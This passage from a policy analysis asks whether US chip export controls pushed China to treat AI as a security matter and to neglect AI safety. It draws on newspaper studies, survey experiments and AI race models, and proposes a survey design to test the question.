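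The trade war is a stronger explanation for the jump in 2018 than Xi's rise, since he had already been in power for more than five years. President Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods in March 2018, less than a month before the ZTE order, so a monthly count of words cannot separate the effects of the two. The content of the articles helps separate them, because many name ZTE and its chips. But some of the later articles complain about protectionism in general, so the tariffs probably caused part of the rise.

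Another reason for caution is that "chokepoint" became a popular slogan around the time of the ZTE ban, so counts of the word would jump even if the underlying worry was old. Chinese officials already had this worry in 2016, when the national innovation strategy said that critical core technologies had long been "subject to the control of others". A Party document of May 2018 repeated that phrase and added "chokepoint". The newspaper counts therefore probably exaggerate how suddenly officials began to worry, although the worry did spread to many more newspapers.

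Henry Farrell, one of the study's four authors, cautions in *Why China is going it alone on technology*, a summary for his newsletter, that "this is correlation, not causation." He thinks the shocks are the most obvious explanation, but adds that nobody can know what would have happened if the United States had left ZTE and Huawei alone, and that China might eventually have ended up in much the same place.

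The data also end in December 2021, ten months before the United States restricted AI chips for China as a whole. Applying the results to those controls assumes that they had a similar effect, and the theory of knowledge shocks gives a reason to doubt this, because a shock has to be unexpected. After the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, Chinese officials knew that Washington was willing to cut off chips, so they learned less from the 2022 controls, and probably less still from the remote-access rule of November 2026. If so, each new control damages trust less than the one before.

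Denial does not always produce a shock, either. Washington blocked Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers in 2015, but this apparently did not increase the use of decoupling terms, which Tan and colleagues first see rising in 2018. The ZTE ban, by contrast, threatened to destroy one of China's best-known companies within weeks. A measure's effect on the target state may depend more on how visible the damage is than on how much technology is withheld.

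### From newspapers to institutions

Because newspapers can repeat a slogan without any change in government policy, Tan and colleagues also searched the laws and policies of China's highest bodies: the Party's Central Committee, the national legislature and the State Council (the cabinet). Documents mentioning "network security" became more common after the Snowden leaks, and those mentioning "chokepoint" or "whole-of-nation system" became more common from 2018.

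New institutions also followed. In February 2014 the Party set up a leading group on network security, chaired by Xi, to settle disputes between agencies with overlapping powers. A network security law came in 2016. After the ZTE order, the legislature's 2021 budget resolution called for spending on chokepoint technologies, and in 2023 the Party created a central commission to oversee science and technology. The State Council cited "external containment and suppression" as one reason for the 2023 changes. This is probably about as direct an official link between denial and a change in Chinese government as anyone will find, though a government has an incentive to blame foreigners for a reform it wants anyway.

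Xi's speeches on China's five-year plans also changed. When he introduced the plan for 2016 to 2020, he connected technology with national security only once. In his 2020 speech on the next plan, he called security "a prerequisite for development". Security in this sense covers pandemics, finance and food as well as chips, and Xi was speaking in the first year of Covid-19, so denial can explain only part of the change.

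The later work of these institutions complicates the story of crowding out. The office of the 2014 leading group is the CAC, the internet regulator that later wrote many of China's AI rules. So alarm about foreign technology strengthened the agency that now restrains Chinese AI companies, even if much of that restraint is censorship. Tan and colleagues note that Snowden's leaks raised similar fears in Europe and contributed to new data privacy laws there. A shock about foreign technology can therefore produce regulation as well as a race. However, the leaks revealed spying, which rules are a natural defense against, whereas the natural defense against a chip ban is to make more chips.

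### What Beijing gains from a threat

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng applies securitization theory to Chinese AI, whereas Tan and colleagues studied science and technology in general. Zeng argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's historical anxiety about falling behind in technology and the regime's concern for its own survival made this easier. In his account, rivalry with other great powers added to the trend but did not create it.

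Even in a one-party state, the central government has to persuade its own officials. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley 2025) describes how loosely Beijing controlled its AI program. The national AI plan of 2017 stressed competitiveness and national security, and local governments took it as permission to build AI industrial parks and compete with one another for growth. In July 2025 Xi was still publicly criticizing them for reckless investment. American export controls give Beijing a convincing reason to demand discipline because they are a real foreign threat.

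If Zeng is right, denial lends credibility to a story Beijing already wanted to tell. Ending the controls would remove some of the best evidence for that story, but Beijing would still have a motive to tell it. Zeng also thinks the strategy could backfire, because an inward-looking, nationalistic approach could seriously damage China's AI industry.

Zeng's later *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) argues that the chatbot's success frightened Beijing in two ways. It suggested that China was losing ground to the United States, and it threatened the Party's control over ideas, since a foreign model might tell Chinese users anything. The government responded by regulating generative AI and pushing Chinese developers to catch up. China's progress, especially DeepSeek's, then alarmed the Americans. *A Reshaped World?*, CSIS's translation of an article by scholars at China's Huaqiao University,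 also combines the two concerns. The scholars expect leadership in AI to shape the balance of power partly through productivity and partly through control of information.

This is a problem for the simple version of the backfire claim, because ChatGPT was an American success, not a case of denial. The double threat also shows that security concerns can produce rules and acceleration at the same time. The rules mostly protected the regime, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on dangerous capabilities.

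### Self-reliance before the controls

The most serious objection to the idea that denial securitized Chinese technology is that self-reliance came first. Chinese leaders have used the term since the 1930s. In 2014, four years before the ZTE order, the government issued guidelines for building a domestic chip industry. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors within ten years. In his first term, Xi called dependence on foreign core technologies China's "greatest hidden peril", which already sounds like securitization.

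The 2017 AI plan also predates the ZTE order, and it owed at least as much to confidence as to fear. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's approach partly to its success in 5G mobile networks, where Huawei and ZTE had done well with state support. Leaders expected similar success in AI. Another influence was AlphaGo, a foreign success that caused alarm, as ChatGPT did. This Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. De Seta describes it as a "quasi-Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie the next year, the authorities banned Chinese websites from broadcasting the match.

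*Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) puts the turn to security earlier still, dating the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese technology policy to 2012. This broad periodization follows the change of leaders and cannot separate Xi's influence from that of the Snowden leaks a few months later. Either way, securitization began well before the United States denied China technology on a large scale.

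The objection is right about the goal, but Chinese leaders from Mao onward combined self-reliance with buying foreign machines and expertise, and until the early 2010s China's innovation policy relied on foreign investment and research partnerships. China also remained far from the 70 percent target in 2024, when estimates cited by Bartley put it at about 30 percent. Denial gave companies that had preferred better and cheaper American chips a reason to take self-reliance seriously. Xi himself said in Heilongjiang in September 2018 that protectionism and the difficulty of obtaining key technologies were forcing China onto the road of self-reliance.

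### What denial added

Denial very probably intensified China's push for self-reliance, though that push and China's interest in AI were already official policy before April 2018. The timing, the wording of the articles and the spread of alarm to newspapers that had favored openness all support this, though the tariffs may also have contributed.

The case that denial led to new institutions is weaker. The 2014 leading group followed the Snowden leaks, so denial cannot explain it. The whole-of-nation system and the 2023 science commission are better candidates, since officials linked them to foreign pressure. Bartley argues that American export bans led Beijing to take central control of AI after 2022. But the two documents he cites, a July 2021 plan for data centers and a set of guidelines for AI applications from August 2022, came out before the chip controls of October 2022. They could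 still be late reactions to the measures against Huawei.

Denial mostly turned China's dependence on foreign technology into a security matter. The "chokepoint" documents that Tan and colleagues found cover semiconductors and aircraft engines, but also seeds, farm machinery and deep-sea exploration. The danger they describe is that a foreigner will cut off something China needs. A government with that fear will spend heavily on domestic chips, but it need not believe that it must build the most powerful AI model first, or that safety tests are dispensable. The Wire China argued during Trump's second term that China did not appear to be racing toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, although the idea of such a race was central to American rhetoric.

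None of these studies measures attitudes to AI safety. Tan and colleagues counted words about networks and supply chains, and Zeng's subject is how AI became a security issue. They can support the first premise and part of the second, but not the claim that security concerns displaced safety. The newspaper data are public, so researchers could extend them past 2021 and add terms for AI accidents, biological weapons and loss of human control. Because ChatGPT would have increased coverage of these risks everywhere, the useful comparison is between newspapers. If security concerns displaced safety, the newspapers whose use of "chokepoint" rose most after 2018 should have given these risks less coverage than the others did.

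## What survey experiments show about publics under denial

Survey experiments can test how ordinary people respond to foreign pressure. Researchers randomly assign some respondents to read about such pressure, ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck should come from the text. In China, such experiments have covered trade, technology cooperation and personal data. They show that foreign pressure makes people less open to cooperation and more willing to help Chinese companies, but they don't measure support for limits on dangerous AI.

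### Giving up privacy for national strength

The experiment closest to AI safety is about privacy. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then measured people's willingness to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government. Their main result is that the reminders made people more willing to share data with companies. They also conclude that the effect can extend to the government.

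After reminders of a national contest, people became less protective of their own data, which is roughly what crowding out would look like in one person's choices. The reminders also strengthened the belief that data is a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI.

Lee and colleagues think nationalism explains the effect, because men and college graduates responded more strongly. This evidence is indirect, since men and graduates may differ from other people in many ways besides national feeling, such as how much they know about AI or expect to gain from it. The belief about competitiveness suggests a more practical motive, that people share data because they think it will help. Both motives could be at work. If people learned that extra data made little difference to Chinese AI, those with the practical motive would probably stop sharing, while those who share out of loyalty might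 carry on.

Lee and colleagues also draw their conclusion about the AI race and sanctions reminders together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of denial. A text about the AI race need not mention that anyone is withholding anything, so its effect is evidence about race framing. The sanctions text would have to produce a larger effect to show that denial adds something.

Privacy is a reasonable proxy for product rules, since both limit what companies may do with their users and both can look like a handicap in a race. It is a much weaker proxy for frontier-risk rules, because people who share their data mostly risk their own information, while dropping tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons puts everyone at risk. People who share their data also don't necessarily want weaker privacy law, since they may still want the state to punish companies that misuse the data. Patriotism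 could even increase support for frontier safety, if people see a dangerous model as a threat to the nation.

### Tariffs and technology cooperation

A larger set of experiments tested whether American trade barriers make Chinese people less open to the world. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) ran three online surveys in China, each with about 3,000 people. (Yeling Tan is also the lead author of the newspaper study.) All respondents rated how China should change its trade barriers, from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). Some first read that the United States had raised its own barriers that year.

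| Survey | Wanted higher barriers, no reminder | Wanted higher barriers, after reminder | Fall in average support for open trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 13% | 26% | about 0.7 points |
| July–August 2019 | 53% | 68% | 0.7 points |
| April–May 2021 | 52% | 70% | 0.9 points |

Reminders had a similar effect in each survey, despite different American presidents and very different news climates. The biggest change was among people who read no reminder. Their support for higher barriers rose from 13 to 53 percent within a few months in 2019, and their average support for open trade fell by about 2 points, roughly three times the effect of a reminder. During those months, President Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods, and the US government put Huawei on the Entity List. Steinberg and Tan found that differences in age, education and other recorded traits between the two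 samples could not explain the fall. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the tariffs from that of the action against Huawei.

The first two surveys also included technology experiments, in which respondents who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely than the others to favor technology cooperation with foreign firms. This is better evidence on denial than the tariff results because the treatment concerns technology. However, working with a foreign company is a commercial choice, so the experiments don't show whether denial also reduces support for restrictions on one's own side, such as an agreement to limit a dangerous model.

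One result from the second survey casts some doubt on the premise that hostility drives the reaction. Some people read that the United States had raised tariffs on all its major trading partners, and others read that it had hit China hardest while sparing other countries. Average support for open trade was 3.64 in the first group and 3.50 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feeling singled out, as the targets of technology denial may, seems to have added little to the reaction.

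The reaction was weaker when Steinberg and Tan also told respondents that retaliatory tariffs would break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Average support for open trade recovered by 0.4 points, more than half of the drop the reminder had caused. An existing commitment may therefore protect cooperation on AI safety during a dispute over chips, but China and the United States have no AI treaty with comparable rules.

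### Why a quarrel with one country can spread

Steinberg and Tan distinguish two forms of reciprocity. Under direct reciprocity, people want to treat a country as it has treated them, for example by answering American barriers with barriers against American goods. Under generalized reciprocity, bad treatment by one country makes people less cooperative with every country. This may happen because they resent the treatment, conclude that nobody follows the rules anymore, or notice how exposed their country is (the individual version of a knowledge shock).

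To separate the two, the 2021 survey also asked about trade with the United States specifically. The reminder lowered support for that by 0.168 points. Each point of support for American trade went with 0.450 points of support for trade in general, after the researchers accounted for the reminder and for traits such as age and income. Multiplying the two numbers gives the part of the effect that runs through feelings about American trade:

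$$-0.168 \times 0.450 \approx -0.08$$

The total effect was −0.90, so direct reciprocity explains about 9 percent of it. Steinberg and Tan take the large remainder as a sign of generalized reciprocity.

That estimate probably understates direct reciprocity. Support for trade with the United States was already only 2.6 out of 10 among people who read no reminder. Many had apparently decided to retaliate before the survey began, so the reminder could change their views less. The order of the questions may also have lowered the estimate, though Steinberg and Tan calculate that even a large distortion from this would leave direct reciprocity below 40 percent of the total. The remainder also includes every other way the reminder could have worked, so it isn't a clean measure of generalized reciprocity.

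If direct reciprocity dominates, Chinese people would turn against an AI safety deal with Washington but could still support one through the United Nations. If generalized reciprocity dominates, support for both would fall. Neither kind of reciprocity has implications for safety rules inside China, because a domestic rule is not a favor to another country. The experiments therefore fit the premise about engagement abroad better than the one about regulation at home.

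Steinberg and Tan also ran an experiment in Argentina in December 2019, days after Trump announced tariffs on Argentine metals. Telling people about the tariffs cut support for freer trade by 7.6 percentage points, so the Chinese reaction is unlikely to come only from nationalism or state media.

### What people want done about the chip controls

The Carter Center and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 1, 2026, and asked how China should respond to continued American chip restrictions. In the resulting report, *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, 40 percent chose limiting exports of rare earths, the metals needed for many electronics and weapons. Another 35 percent chose investing more in Chinese chips, 21 percent chose getting around the restrictions through third countries, and only 4 percent chose negotiating with the United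 States.

These answers support the idea that denial hardens attitudes toward the denying state, but there is no comparison group without denial. None of the response options involved relaxing AI rules or leaving AI safety talks. People who want to retaliate with rare earths may not want to do so by dropping safety tests, and retaliating can reduce their anger as well as express it.

Distrust does not rule out cooperation. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, found in spring 2025 that only 17 percent of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment. In the Carter Center's later survey, 73 percent called the United States a threat to China's national security, yet 57 percent expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement.

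### Whether sanctions rally people to their government

A "rally around the flag" is a rise in support for leaders when their country faces an outside threat. Such rallies matter here because securitization depends on an audience accepting the leaders' account of the threat. A rally would not by itself make a country less careful, since a more popular government could also impose stricter rules on its companies.

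*Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) compares surveys taken in China before and after the start of two conflicts, the trade war and the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands (Senkaku in Japanese). Hostility to foreigners rose moderately in these conflicts, but solidarity with the nation and support for the political system stayed about the same.

In August 2018 and January 2019, Yue also presented more than 3,000 Chinese citizens with hypothetical outcomes of the trade war. People approved more of a government that stood firm when they thought this protected China's reputation, and less when they thought it hurt the economy. In August, economic losses mattered at most a fifth as much as reputation. By January they mattered about half as much, and among people with warmer views of the United States, about as much. Patriotic support for a hard line apparently weakens as economic losses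 become visible. Chip controls may not have this effect, because few consumers notice when an AI company is short of chips.

Some of the best experimental evidence on sanctions themselves comes from Russia. *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye 2017) describes two nationally representative surveys, of 2,000 people in November 2016 and 1,600 in January 2017. Respondents rated their support for the Russian leadership from 1 to 5. In the first survey, the average was 3.52 with no reminder of sanctions, 3.40 after a reminder of American sanctions and 3.46 after a reminder of European sanctions. In the second, it was 3.59 with no reminder and 3.71 after a reminder of American sanctions. None of these differences was statistically significant.

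Average support did rise, to 3.95, when interviewers said that the United States had imposed the sanctions over Russia's annexation of Crimea. Many Russians approved of the annexation, so a simple comparison of approval ratings before and after the sanctions would have wrongly attributed support gained from the annexation to the sanctions. Frye's later article, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, also reports that information about sanctions led some groups to withdraw support from the government.

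The sanctions did make Russians like the United States less. In the first survey, average support for it fell from 2.10 to 1.92 when people were reminded of the sanctions. But in the second, people who read that experts expected Trump to weaken the sanctions rated the United States about 0.31 points higher than people who read nothing. This is unusual evidence on the effects of easing pressure, and it suggests that some of the ill will is reversible, although people who like a country more won't necessarily accept its proposals.

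Frye concludes that policymakers should not worry much about a rally. His experiments are too narrow to settle this, because they gave Russians only a one-line reminder of sanctions they had already lived under for more than two years. Election results also suggest a rally, since Putin and his party gained votes in districts that lost more trade to the sanctions. Average exposure raised their vote share by about 13 percent. The sanctions may have built support gradually in the places they hurt, which a reminder could not reproduce.

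### Iran and the army

The Iranian figures look like a very strong rally, but most of the evidence is not experimental. Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026), in *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity*, compared results of the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, from 2005 with those from early 2020, at the height of the American "maximum pressure" sanctions. The share of Iranians who were very proud of their nationality rose from 63 to 84 percent. The share with great confidence in the armed forces rose from 21 to 70 percent, while the share with great confidence in the civilian government rose only from 17 to 19 percent.

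Other events in the fifteen years between the two rounds of interviews could explain much of this. Farzanegan and Gholipour treat the sanctions as the only major external shock of the period, but in January 2020, about two months before the second round, an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's best-known general. That could easily have raised confidence in the army. The share of Iranians who put strong defense first also rose, from 13 to 35 percent, but the average across all countries in the survey rose from 11 to 22 percent, so about half of the Iranian increase may reflect a trend across countries.

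If the pattern is real, pressure increases support for soldiers but hardly changes support for civilian institutions. That could strengthen the army relative to civilian ministries and change who decides how a technology develops, even if overall support for the government barely moves.

Evidence from Iran gives reasons to expect both a rally around the leader and its absence. *Outgroup Inflicted Economic Failure Solidifying the Position of the Leader* (Maftouni, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in Tehran in which someone blocked a group leader from handing out money. The tendency to oust the leader rose by 0.25 when a member of the same group was responsible, and fell by 0.38 when the leader of another group was. Participants knew who was to blame, whereas people outside the laboratory argue about it. In polls collected since 2015 by CISSM (2026), a security studies center at the University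 of Maryland, more Iranians have consistently blamed the state of the economy on domestic mismanagement and corruption than on foreign sanctions. The share blaming sanctions rose by only about 6 points, to 38 percent, between January 2018 and May 2019, even though the United States left the nuclear deal during that period.

In an older poll, Gallup asked who was to blame for the sanctions, and 46 percent of Iranians blamed the United States while only 13 percent blamed their own government. CISSM asked instead what had hurt the economy most. The two results need not conflict, because people can blame Washington for the sanctions and still think their own officials did more damage to the economy.

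### When paying for restraint backfires

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) is the Iranian experiment that bears most directly on technological restraint. It tested how 1,997 Iranians reacted to deals over the nuclear program. For a small but politically significant group, nuclear energy had become a "sacred value", something they would not trade for money or comfort. Both economic threats and economic rewards made these people angrier and more opposed to a deal. The pattern did not appear for nuclear weapons.

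This is the clearest experimental case of outside pressure reducing acceptance of limits on a technology. It also weakens the case for offering to sell chips in return for safety limits. If some Chinese people came to regard advanced AI as a sacred national goal, such an offer could offend them as much as a refusal to sell. The trade could still work for everyone else. Dehghani and colleagues found the effect only in a minority, even on a program that Iran's leaders had tied to national honor for years.

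Iranian opinion hardened further after Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025. According to a University of Maryland summary, a slim majority now wants a nuclear deterrent, for the first time in the university's polling. Because bombing is such an extreme form of pressure, this shift is very weak evidence about the effects of export controls.

### What Chinese people already think about AI rules

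Chinese support for AI regulation is high after more than three years of chip controls. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed about 14,000 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chinese respondents' average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, the highest of the seven countries. The American average was 5.40. Support was already high in April 2024, when 85 percent of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities wanted the government to regulate AI.

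Lundgren and Tallberg tested which rules people would accept if they had to give something up, which general support for "regulation" doesn't show. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal was meant either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level.

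Across the seven countries, putting safety first made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to win. In China the preference for safety was much weaker and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072), though it was significant without the weights that correct for an unrepresentative sample. Chinese respondents also preferred national to international rules. The backfire claim would predict both findings, but other explanations also fit. Indian respondents also had a weak preference for safety, although the United States has not run a comparable campaign to keep India from advanced chips. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries care more about growth because their economies are at an earlier stage of development. Americans also showed no clear preference for international rules, which suggests that citizens of leading AI powers want to keep control at home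 whether or not anyone denies them technology.

### Samples, caution and time

Most of the Chinese experiments recruited volunteers online, so their participants are younger and better educated than the population. *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, by the political scientist Dimitar Gueorguiev, describes two 2021 polls in which about 66 percent of respondents had a bachelor's degree, compared with 10 percent of Chinese internet users. This difference matters less if everyone reacts to a reminder in the same way. Steinberg and Tan tested whether age, income or education changed the reaction, and only one of 21 tests was significant, about what chance alone would produce. But Lee and colleagues found that graduates reacted more strongly on privacy, so their result may exaggerate the effect on the whole population.

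Self-censorship is harder to fix. Chinese respondents may give patriotic answers because these are politically safe. If they do so equally in every group, the bias cancels out when researchers compare groups. But respondents who are reminded of American sanctions may infer that a patriotic answer is expected, and then the experiment measures caution as well as belief. The Party promotes both faster AI development and safety oversight, so the politically safe answer to questions about AI safety is less obvious. That makes the topic somewhat easier to study than trade with the United States.

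Gueorguiev also challenges the idea that outside pressure is what makes Chinese opinion tougher. He defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation, and concludes that in his polls it reflected domestic factors more than a reaction to foreign pressure. Most respondents saw relations with the United States as tense and competitive but manageable. The pressure he considers includes moral criticism of China, which causes people no material loss, so his findings are weaker evidence against claims about sanctions than against claims about criticism.

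None of the experiments shows how long the effects last, because people answered minutes after reading the text. Experiments with Chinese television news have found effects on opinion up to 48 hours later, but building a regulatory system takes years. The trade surveys may reflect a more lasting effect, since support for open trade among people who read no reminder stayed near its lower level from the summer of 2019 to the spring of 2021. However, American tariffs also stayed in place, so people may still have been reacting to that pressure.

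A deeper problem is that these experiments test the effect of reminding people about American restrictions, not the effect of the restrictions themselves. Everyone surveyed already lived in a country under those restrictions, including those who read nothing about them, so the experiments can't show what people would have believed without the restrictions. The results will understate the effect of denial if most people had already reacted to it, and exaggerate how much the controls matter in daily life if people rarely think about chips.

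### From opinion to policy

Chinese leaders pay attention to public opinion on trade. In 2018 the government asked the public how to respond to Trump's threatened tariffs, then cited public support when it retaliated. But Gueorguiev notes that China has no elections to turn opinion into pressure, and the state has great power to shape opinion on foreign affairs. Beijing may therefore use popular anger more than it yields to it.

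Public pressure probably matters even less for frontier AI safety, because tariffs affect people's jobs and prices, while most people have probably never heard of tests for whether a model can help make a pathogen. Officials, scientists and company managers have more influence. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. If the same is true of the people who shape Chinese AI policy, surveys of the public may overstate their support for safety rules.

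### An experiment on denial and frontier safety

No published experiment appears to have tested whether technology denial changes support for frontier safety rules. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run, since Chinese respondents already answer survey questions about both chip restrictions and AI regulation. Randomly assigning respondents to four groups would be enough to separate the effect of denial from the effect of feeling behind.

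| Group | What respondents read | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Control | What AI models can do | Starting point |
| Lag | The same, plus that Chinese models trail American ones by several months | Against control: the effect of being behind |
| Denial | The lag text, plus that the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips | Against lag: the effect of denial itself |
| Easing | The denial text, plus a request to imagine that the United States lifts the restrictions but the gap stays the same | Against denial: whether the effect is reversible |

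Neutral sentences would make the texts equally long. Afterwards, all respondents would rate five rules from 1 to 7. Two would be domestic. The first would require testing models before release for their ability to help with biological weapons and for the risk of losing human control, and the second would ban publishing the weights of models that fail. Two more would be agreements with inspections, one between China and the United States and one through the United Nations. The fifth, a rule on labeling AI-generated content, would serve as a comparison. The questions should name each danger and avoid the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

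If the backfire claim is right, support for the tests and the ban should be lower in the denial group than in the lag group, while support for labeling should change little. If the cause is a perceived lag, support should already drop in the lag group, and denial should not lower it further. A drop in support for the American agreement alone would point to direct reciprocity, and a drop for both agreements would point to generalized reciprocity.

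The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of how much they vary) and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two $z$ values set the protection against false alarms and missed effects. Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese data give a standard deviation of 1.00 for general support for regulation. A difference of 0.15 points would be small but worth knowing about, and far below the effects in the trade experiments. With three planned comparisons, a 5 percent overall risk of a false alarm and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the $z$ values are 2.39 and 1.28. That requires about 1,200 people per group, or 4,800 in total.

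In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, 31 percent of Chinese respondents failed an attention check. If a new study put such a check before the texts and dropped those who failed, it would need to recruit about 7,000 people. Opinions on specific rules may also vary more than opinions on regulation in general. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the same sample would reliably detect only differences of about 0.21 points or more. Interviewing the same people again two weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

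A second sample should come from people who build or regulate AI. They are hard to recruit, so it would make sense to give them only the lag and denial texts. With 200 Chinese AI engineers in each group, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between the groups, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They could also ask the engineers how many weeks they would delay a model's release to finish its safety tests, a question the public cannot answer.

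## Whether falling behind in a race makes a program cut safety

Technology denial could change how carefully states build AI even if it made nobody angrier or more nationalistic. By slowing the target state, it gives the state in front a longer lead, so that state can take precautions that might make it lose a closer race. The effect on the state behind is harder to predict, because it may decide that skipping safety work is its only chance, or it may conclude that it can't win and stop trying. Mathematical models of races can't predict which will happen in China, but they do show which factors the outcome depends on.

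### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is how well it would do with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, while the losers' projects do no harm.

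A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team's payoff is $1 - e$, where $e$ is "enmity". A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense is broader than dislike. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note that it can be high because two states are old rivals or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Chinese officials could therefore have high enmity in an AI race without resenting the United States, if they expected it to use a decisive lead against them.

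### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose there are two states, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $d$. Armstrong and colleagues give the result for this case with little derivation, but it takes only a few steps:

1. The leader chooses safety $s$. To overtake it, the follower must make up for its lower capability with fewer precautions, so its own safety has to be just below $s - d$.
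2. If the follower does this, it wins, and its expected payoff is about $s - d$.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $(1 - e)s$.
4. Overtaking therefore pays when $s - d > (1 - e)s$, which simplifies to $s > d/e$.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without inviting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{e}\right)$$

This matches the formula in the paper, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also derive from a more general model, in the limit where the higher score always wins. They also find that the follower chooses $(1 - e)$ times the leader's safety. Below the cap, this makes the two scores equal, so the follower would win if the leader were any more cautious.

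With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The table shows the leader's safety for different increases in enmity if denial widens the lead to 0.3.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Denial, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Denial, slightly more enmity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% |
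| Denial, more enmity | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 60% |
| Denial, much more enmity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |

The leader becomes safer only if its lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Here the lead grows by half, so the leader breaks even if enmity also grows by half, from 0.5 to 0.75. The follower breaks even at 0.6. If enmity ends up between 0.6 and 0.75, the backfire claim would be true of the target state, which would take less care than it would have without denial. The controls would still make a disaster less likely, because the leader wins the race and would be more careful than it would have been without them.

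Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but steps 2 to 4 use only the follower's. The target state's fear of losing limits how cautious the leader can be. A denying state could therefore feel no hostility and still have to cut its own safety work because its policy had frightened the target state.

### When the follower gambles and when it gives up

That calculation assumes that the follower knows how far behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. With two teams, a team of capability $x$ then chooses safety of

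$$s(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{x}{1 + e}\right)$$

so weaker teams take less care. A strong team that cuts corners endangers a victory it would probably have had anyway, whereas a weak team has little to spoil. At enmity of 0.5, denial that reduced a state's capability from 0.9 to 0.6 would lower its safety from 0.6 to 0.4, even with no rise in hostility. But the formula treats capability as a private matter of luck, and export controls are public. A rival that knew about them would also change its behavior, which this version leaves out.

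The same denial can therefore make the follower more careful or less careful, depending on whether it can see the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of a hidden gap with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, so the country rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a state will hurry when it thinks it is losing, but weaker evidence that it will cut safety, because the example is about the number of missiles, not accidents or skipped tests.

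In AI the gap is partly visible. Anyone can test released models, but a developer can keep its best model secret.

Cutting corners also has to work. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure this with "decisiveness", written $m$. If two states have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1) + \exp(m k_2)}$$

An advantage of 0.1 gives a program a 52 percent chance of winning when $m = 1$, 73 percent when $m = 10$ and over 99 percent when $m = 50$. When $m$ is low, luck mostly decides the race, so states have little reason to sacrifice safety. They have much more reason to do so once engineers know what to build and only speed separates the competitors. If chip controls raise enmity by the same amount whenever they are imposed, they would therefore be riskier late in a race than early.

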